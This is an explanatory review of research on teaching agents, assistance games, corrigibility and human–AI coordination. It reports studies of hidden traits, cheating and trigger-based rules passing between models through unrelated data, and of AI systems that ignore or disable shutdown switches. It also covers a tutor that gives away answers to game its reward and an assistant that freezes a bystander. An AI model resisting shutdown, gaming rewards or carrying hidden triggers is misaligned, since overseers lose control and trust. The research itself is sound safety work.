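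### Six ways to reward a teacher

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried six other rewards, each a different measure of what the student had learned from the advice. The table gives the team's average final score in the repeated game, the corridor, and a larger room of 17 by 5 squares.

| Reward for advice | What it measures | Repeated game | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No teaching) | | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
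| Joint value gain | Rise in the team's expected score after the student's update | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Q-teaching reward | Teacher's estimate of how much better the best action is than the one the student intended | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Loss gain | Fall in the student's training loss | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Loss gradient gain | Size of the change that the lesson calls for in the student's policy | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
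| TD gain | Fall in the error of the student's predictions | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Value estimation gain | 1 if the student's own estimate of its prospects passes a threshold, otherwise 0 | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

All six rewards led to better results than no teaching in the repeated game, but only value estimation gain did so in all three tasks. In the corridor, the other five left the agents worse off than no teaching. Joint value gain is the most direct measure, but it varied so much between runs that it sometimes destabilised training, and it requires replaying the game after every piece of advice. The Q-teaching reward is the same for good and bad advice on any single move, because its formula includes the action the student intended but not the one the teacher recommended.

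Omidshafiei and colleagues suspect that the crudest measure worked best because a yes-or-no reward filters out noise in the student's learning. Rewarding confidence is still risky, because a student can be confident and wrong, but in these games the confident students also played well and learned faster. The area under their learning curve, measured with the advice switched off, was 71 in the corridor, compared with 36 without teaching, and 79 in the room, compared with 22.

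The hand-written rules worked poorly when partners needed to act differently from each other. Four rules that had a trained expert recommend its own best action scored 0.45 in the repeated game, far below the score without teaching. In another test, the researchers rotated one agent's controls, so the command that moved one agent up moved the other left. Two of the expert rules had worked well in the room with matching controls, but their learning curves now fell to zero. LeCTR did best at every rotation because its teachers learn which of the *student's* actions are worth recommending.

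Some of what the teachers learned transferred to a rearranged room, where advice from their frozen policies raised the area from 24 to 68. The agents also taught differently when each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.5. Without the penalty, both had sent each other in opposite directions. With it, one agent took the lead and advised moves opposite to its own, while the other rarely gave advice.

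### Teaching with sub-goals

LeCTR's students were simple learners that updated their estimates after each move, using only that move. Deep networks usually learn from random batches of stored experience. If a teacher's latest advice goes into a batch with forty older pieces of advice and the student improves, it is unclear which piece helped. This is the credit assignment problem again, with a much longer delay. If students need 500 episodes to master a task, the teacher has to plan over a period 500 times as long as the students do.

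*Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with hierarchical multiagent teaching, or HMAT. Each agent has a manager, which sets a sub-goal every few steps, and a worker, which makes the individual moves to reach it. Teachers advise the manager, so each recommendation covers several moves and is closer to "get behind the box" than to "push left a little".

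HMAT solves the credit problem with temporary copies of the students. After the agents play a whole episode with advice, the program copies their task policies, trains the copies on that episode alone, and lets them practise without help. The teacher's reward is the total reward the copies earn while practising. Since the copies have seen no other new advice, their results reflect what that episode taught them. Afterwards the real students train on all the data, including the practice runs.

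Kim and colleagues tested HMAT in two games about pushing boxes to targets. In the first, a box moves only if both agents push it, and one of them already knows how. The second has a light box and one three times as heavy. Each agent has experience with a different box, so each has something to teach. The figures are areas under the learning curve:

| Students (all deep networks) | One box | Two boxes |
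|---|---|---|
| Single actions, no teaching | 148 | 1,833 |
| Single actions, HMAT's way of rewarding teachers | 274 | 2,608 |
| Sub-goals, no teaching | 427 | 4,288 |
| Sub-goals, LeCTR's teaching | 265 | 2,820 |
| Sub-goals, HMAT | 458 | 5,032 |

Most of the gain came from giving the agents sub-goals, which nearly tripled the one-box figure before any teaching. HMAT's teaching then added 7 per cent with one box and 17 per cent with two. LeCTR's teaching made the students learn more slowly than they did without a teacher, which fits Kim and colleagues' account of wrongly assigned credit. A hand-written rule for advising sub-goals came fairly close to HMAT, with 433 and 4,691. But the learned teachers also helped students they had not taught before, which knew how to push the box in other directions (400, compared with 369 without teaching).

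### Explaining an answer the teacher already has

A language model can teach with explanations, and developers already train small models on the written reasoning of large ones, a practice called distillation. The large model has usually learned to solve problems, and nothing in its training rewarded it for being easy to learn from. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave their teacher both the question and the correct solution and asked only for an explanation connecting them. A separate student model then scores the explanation:

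reward = r_SS − λ · r_KL

r_SS = average log p + α · lowest log p

r_KL = average D + α · largest D

In the first term, p is the probability the student gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation. In the second term, D measures how much the predictions of the teacher, which has seen the solution, differ at each token of the explanation from those of a student that has seen only the question and the explanation so far. D is large when a step would not seem to follow from what the student has read. The weights were λ = 3 and α = 0.01, and the small α terms keep one very bad token from being hidden by averaging over many tokens.

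The second term favors explaining the answer over simply stating it, as an example with invented values and no α terms shows. An explanation that only states the answer might have r_SS = −0.1, because the student can copy it, but r_KL = 1.5. Its reward is −0.1 − 3 × 1.5 = −4.6. A step-by-step explanation with r_SS = −0.4 and r_KL = 0.3 gets a higher reward, −0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −1.3, even though it makes the answer slightly less likely.

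The teacher had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on its explanations and compared them with students trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science:

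| What the student trained on | 7-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.17 | 53.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, cleaned up afterwards | 46.60 | 71.47 |
| The small teacher's explanations, unedited | 49.50 | 73.23 |

R1 itself scored 82.87 on these tests, so being better at solving problems did not make it the better teacher here, though it also had to teach without being given the solutions. When Cetin and colleagues removed r_KL, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, and its 7-billion-parameter students' score fell to 34.10, below that of the model they had started from. LeCTR's teachers had failed in much the same way when they were rewarded for the team's score.

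The reward is still a stand-in for learning, because the scoring student reads each explanation but doesn't train on it. To test how well the reward predicts learning, Cetin and colleagues sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each. Students trained on higher-reward sets tended to score higher, with a correlation above 0.89. The teacher could also explain a kind of arithmetic puzzle it hadn't trained on, and its students solved more of these puzzles than a model trained on them directly by reinforcement learning. However, the teacher needs a correct solution for every problem, and it did not adapt as its student improved.

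### Tutors that talk with their students

Several successors from 2026 put the student into a conversation. The most informative on the subject of rewards is by Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*. An earlier system had tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so giving away the answer was the easiest way to raise the score. Macina and colleagues tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so that only the student's own notes could help. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

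gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A student that goes from 40 to 55 per cent has a gain of 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. The tutor also received a penalty if it made a factual mistake or handed over the solution.

The penalty for telling was still needed under the new test. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the penalties gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent for the full method, yet the students' gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Telling no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training without the penalties did not discourage it. Macina and colleagues ran this comparison with one model size and one random seed, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

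After training, the tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently, which is useful, because every conversation ended after one problem, before the benefit of independence could appear. Requests for the student to justify a step, which do help within one conversation, rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent of the tutor's moves in the largest model.

Such training may not always be necessary. With a plain instruction, the largest tutor, at 27 billion parameters, was better at giving just enough help than the leading commercial models tested. But when those models had the marking criteria in their instructions, they did better than the tutor at avoiding excessive help and demanding rigour.

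Students also differ in the help they accept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher with simulated students that accept only certain kinds of help. One accepts a plan, for example, and another an explanation of its latest mistake. A student rejects unsuitable advice and gives a reason, so the teacher has to work out what the student needs. The students solved 36 per cent of problems unaided, 48.6 per cent with the untrained teacher and 69.0 per cent with the trained one. With a teacher that had practised only with undemanding students, they solved 52.0 per cent. Part of the gain presumably comes from learning to satisfy the simulator's filters, though people comparing responses preferred the trained teacher to the untrained one 79.6 per cent of the time.

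In both of these systems the student's network never changes. The student retains what it "learns" only while the conversation stays in its context, so a new conversation would start from nothing. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), the student is itself being trained by reinforcement learning, on simulated household tasks among others. An AI teacher writes hints, revises them when the student keeps making the same mistake, and offers them less often once the student succeeds without them. This is closer to the gradual withdrawal of help that Macina and colleagues' tutor lost in training. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher practises continuing a student's half-finished reasoning to a correct answer, instead of starting again in its own way.

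### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods assume that a student learns from the content of what its teacher writes. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an exception in 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026, that they called subliminal learning: a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the central experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, kept 10,000 examples, and trained a copy of the original model on them. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal,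 the first student often named the teacher's.

The effect varied widely between traits and models. When the test used politicians instead of animals, a student based on Qwen named Trump in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the same model became *less* likely to name the animal its teacher loved. Ministral, a model of similar size, showed almost no effect for any trait. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's (0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so inspecting the data for suspicious numbers would probably not have helped.

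Whether a preference passes between models depends on their origins and perhaps on the training method. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA, a common training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small added component. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, this rose to 50.4 per cent with a medium-sized component but only 10.3 per cent with a very large one. In these tests, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly depended on using the same background instruction in training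 and testing. When they removed that instruction, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. *Beyond Owls*, which Dubiński and colleagues published four months later, found that it can pass on much more than a favourite animal. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. A third learned part of a hidden rule to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. It did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all these students, so their results don't answer Nief and colleagues'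 objection, but they do show that subliminal learning can pass on skills and bad habits under a training method that many developers use. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, where the transfer grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

The shared-origin condition is easy to meet by accident. In Cetin and colleagues' study, the small teacher and the 7-billion-parameter students all started from the same Qwen model, and the students trained on the teacher's raw output. The researchers tested how well the students solved problems, but not whether they picked up any of the teacher's other traits.

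## Helping a person whose goal is hidden in the Minecraft building game

Cetin and colleagues gave their teacher the correct solution before it explained anything, but an assistant usually has to help someone who has told it little or nothing about their goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to do this in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only they can see. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it has to infer the design by watching the person build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

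### A reward that both share and only one knows

The building game is an assistance game, a model with two players, a human and a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this model after identifying two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward would watch them get coffee in the morning and then try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show someone how to make it.

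An assistance game consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that their actions lead from state s to state s′
- Θ, the possible goals; the human observes the true one, θ, and the robot does not
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive
- P₀, the probabilities of the starting states and goals, which both players know
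- γ, the discount factor

The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over all steps t

The human and the robot share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. Sharing the reward gives the robot a reason to help, which can't be taken for granted between language-model agents. Neither teaching by the human nor learning by the robot earns a reward directly, but both can still be worthwhile because they can increase the shared reward.

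Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two paperclips will make 90 more, for a total of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. So the human gives up 0.04 at first to show the robot more clearly what to make, and the total rises by 3.16.

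### When to act, wait or ask

Suppose an assistant knows that a person is building either a greenhouse or a garage, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The person places a glass block. Someone building a greenhouse would do so 80 per cent of the time at this stage, and someone building a garage 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

P(greenhouse | glass) = 0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.8

The assistant could now build the roof, which is worth 10 if it suits the building and −10 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant could first find out whether the roof suits the building, either by waiting for the person's next move, which subtracts 3 for the delay, or by asking, which gets an immediate answer but subtracts 1 for the interruption.

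| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build a greenhouse roof now | 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−10) = 6 |
| Wait for the next move | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Ask | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Asking is best here. If the person is busy and interrupting them carries a penalty of 5, waiting is better. If they have already placed three glass blocks, each as informative as the first, the probability that they are building a greenhouse is about 0.985. Building the roof immediately is then worth about 9.7, more than asking or waiting.

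In the Minecraft game, the assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask the person about their goal, so it can only learn about it by watching them.

The calculation also becomes unmanageable as goals and steps multiply, because the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for assistance games that a pair plays repeatedly. The pair's total reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper also proved that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. That limit applies to the worst case, and houses are far from it because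 their walls and roofs are in predictable places.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built nothing

The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from a collection that people had built in Minecraft and set some aside for testing. The reward is the reduction in the number of block changes still needed to finish the house, so a correct change gives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gives -1.

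They first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free method, which learns from rewards without learning to predict what will happen next. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see but contributed nothing when the house was hidden. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned that placing and breaking blocks tends to reduce reward, and it stopped doing either. The novices in GoalCycle had stopped after one tile for much the same reason. The shared reward made the problem worse, because much of it came from the person's moves, which the assistant barely influences.

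PPO did slightly better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added an auxiliary loss for placing the right ones. They warn that the reward change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may have an incentive to stop the person from working.

### Searching without knowing the goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions, two things PPO had to learn at once. It extends AlphaZero, the chess and Go program that chooses moves by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero can simulate them because it is given the rules and the winning conditions. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see. The network therefore has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each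 position in the finished house, and a probability for each action the person might take next.

A single simulated continuation works like this:

1. The search picks an assistant action, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations and ones that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out what the site would look like after both actions.
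4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If a position has a 0.7 chance of being stone and a 0.3 chance of being empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, takes the network's estimate of future reward from there, and uses the total to update the value of every action on the way.

During training, the program ran 100 simulations for each move and mostly chose the action it had simulated most often. It then adjusted the policy towards the search's choices and the other three outputs towards what had happened, including the true house. As in GoalCycle3D, the designers supplied hidden information during training that the agent would not have later. An additional training term kept the predictions from drifting towards the houses the network had seen most recently. Removing this term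 cut the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 per cent in a smaller test, and an assistant with no memory of earlier moves did not help.

Switching off the search after training did not change the results. The search had trained a good policy that could choose moves by itself.

### Which simulated person to practise with

The assistant needed far more practice than real people could provide, so it trained with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant, and compared several ways to imitate them. Some of the results were:

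| Simulated person | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO to build | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained by AlphaZero to build | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | 42% | 95% |

The models trained by reinforcement learning, PPO and AlphaZero, built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Pure imitation predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and left many houses unfinished. piKL combines the two approaches, searching for rewarding moves while staying close to what the imitation model would do. It behaved most like real people overall and produced the best assistants. Assistants that had practised with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst when paired with other simulated people, because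 they expected a near-perfect builder and misinterpreted ordinary builders' actions.

### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, using the imitation model to simulate the person. They then used piKL to simulate the person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was modelled on how companies train language models. The "autocomplete" assistant learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint. After the same training, the "fine-tuned" assistant also learned to imitate the experienced human assistant.

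| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's block changes | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| piKL | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
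| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison with PPO is convincing, since both methods practised with the same simulated person and the researchers tried many versions of PPO. The comparison with imitation is less even, because the fine-tuned assistant learned from nine sessions with one human assistant, while AssistanceZero practised for more than eight million steps. More recordings might narrow the gap in performance. Laidlaw and colleagues left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings, because raters would struggle to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

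Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with an expert human. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero they needed significantly fewer block changes than alone.

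On their project page, Laidlaw and colleagues show three kinds of help that nobody had programmed. When a person marks the outline of a foundation, the assistant digs out the inside. When a person starts a roof, the assistant continues it while the person works elsewhere. When the assistant has built the walls one block too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps remove the rest.

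### Why an unsure assistant has reason to accept correction

The broken block changed the assistant's behaviour because it was evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to an order to stop. A robot has a plan with value U to the person, and it is unsure what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

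Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead. If the person always stops harmful plans and allows good ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is worth

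10p · (1 − e) − 10(1 − p) · e = 10p − 10e

When the plan is more likely good than bad, the robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, that is, if e < 1 − p. At p = 0.7, the person can be wrong up to 30 per cent of the time, and at p = 0.99, up to 1 per cent. A robot that is certain will not wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result, that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

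Sometimes the robot should not defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because then it can't tell which plans are worth proposing.

The argument also depends on what the robot and the human each know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot has other ways to learn about U, it may do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot can have reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. For example, someone who can't see a crack in a wall might well stop a necessary repair. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will accept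 shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks for it needlessly and that the robot knows what the human has observed. These conditions are hard to meet when an assistant works faster than its user can follow.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

This assumes that the assistant interprets the person's actions correctly. If the person in the earlier example is building a barn but the assistant has considered only greenhouses and garages, the barn starts with a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that starting probability, so it stays at zero whatever the person does.

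In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how the argument for deference can fail in such a case. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programming error reverses a sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better for either value of θ, so the robot learns nothing useful from an order to stop and ignores it. In the 5 per cent of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the result is −50. These cases lower the average by 2.5, and the robot can never produce more than 2, so people are worse off using it whatever orders they give.

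If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the average rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid receiving the order if it finds a way to. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can also backfire, since it may then shut down when nothing is wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that a robot neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and models the problem as an assistance game with a shutdown instruction added.

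More fundamentally, Carey argues that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the robot's model of what they want. This criticism of relying on uncertainty alone seems right to me.

 It leaves open whether designers can make such failures rarer or easier to notice.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a robot's model of what the human cares about is right and the human sometimes errs, the robot does better by acting on its estimate of what the human wants than by following every order. The robot obeys less than it should if the model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant extras. Designers who want to err on the side of obedience should therefore give the robot too many possible goals rather than too few.

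Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a flawed model. A robot that assumes the goal under which the human's orders are most probable will follow the human's first order if any goal in its model could justify it. If the robot is about to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. Carey replies that a check like this catches only the errors it was designed for. Both points hold, and together they favour having a separate shutdown mechanism as well as a robot that is uncertain about the human's goal.

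A robot can also be impossible to correct when the right goal is in its model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, so it expects a block at the side every time under A and half the time under B. If b is its starting probability for A, then after seeing a block at the side,

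P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A can do nothing to get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the human's move as a message. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Starting on top doesn't make B harder to build, because both orders suit B equally well. The researchers prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't make the goal harder to achieve.

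The drawback is that the human has to follow the same convention. Someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then infer the wrong goal with certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is still easier to steer, since a human who understands it can always get either result. But their method doesn't help the person with the barn, because it only chooses among goals already in the model.

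### Help that infers no goal

An assistant with no list of goals can't have the wrong list. It can instead try to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trace this kind of help to work by Yuqing Du and others in 2020 and Vivek Myers and others in 2024. They define empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state S′:

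I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the future. If a person moves in one of four directions at random and all four are open, the moves lead to four different squares and empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, both blocked moves leave the person in the same place, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero. An assistant that clears the boxes has helped without knowing where the person wants to go, though it can't give help that is useful for only one destination.

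Yang and colleagues asked what happens to other people nearby. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids of five by five squares, with walls and movable boxes, and rewarded the assistant either for the user's empowerment or for helping with the user's inferred goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row below covers 100 layouts:

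| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither reward favoured harming the bystander. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it did not help the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

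So empowerment did less harm than goal inference when the assistant had more power, and about as much otherwise. The percentages probably depend on the crowded grids, where moving a box out of one person's way can easily put it in another's. They also count small losses along with large ones, and the simulated bystanders never adapted.

The obvious remedy is to also reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user received significantly less reward. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the bystander, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

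### Goals put into words

People usually tell an assistant at least part of what they want. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extends the assistance game to include speech. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant can infer from the plates that the person probably wants three of each, even though the request doesn't include a number.

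Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. For each possible goal, it works out a plan, checks how well the person's actions fit, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say those words. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) · P(actions | plan) · P(words | plan)

The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the remaining goals. It must not use its own past behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far could conclude that the person's goal needs no help.

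Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 in a simulated household. It inferred goals more accurately and helped more than GPT-4V, a leading model of the time, and more than systems that used only the words or only the actions. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters. It could compare every goal in turn because it chose from a fixed list of four gems in the puzzle or six to twelve tasks in the household, but nobody can list everything a person might ask a chatbot for.

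Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how an assistance game might work without such a list. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another, which could read the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. RLHF usually rewards a single reply, so a confident guess can score better than a question. If the reward were for the whole conversation, a clarifying question could be worth asking, as it was in the greenhouse example. Deceiving the simulated person would gain the assistant nothing unless it also deceived the judge. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the person, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the person hadn't noticed.

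The proposal still depends on the simulated person behaving like a real one, which was already difficult to achieve in the block-building game. It also fixes the task before the conversation starts, but real users often work out what they want as they talk, partly in response to the assistant's suggestions.

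## Working with an unfamiliar partner in Hanabi and Overcooked

The assistant in the Minecraft building game had to work out what its partner wanted. But two players who want the same thing can still fail if they have learned different ways of getting it. Much of the research on this problem uses the card game Hanabi and a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In both, the players share a team reward and know what earns it.

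### The two games

A Hanabi deck has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to lay down each colour in order, earning a point for every correct card, up to a maximum of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. A discard recovers a token, and three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, so players often give hints that convey more than a colour or a number. Someone who points out a single blue card, for example, may mean that it is safe to play.

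In Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The difficulty depends on the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise around a central counter, but they block each other if they go opposite ways. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so neither can serve a soup alone.

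Self-play has produced agents that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, but it works less well when the other player is a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects a score of 3, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to help it reach 8, and both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake. An agent that has only played with copies of itself has had no reason to allow for a partner's mistakes.

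### Ten levers and a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a single choice. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they score 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pick different levers, they score nothing. The nine levers are unmarked, so the players can't both settle on "the first one".

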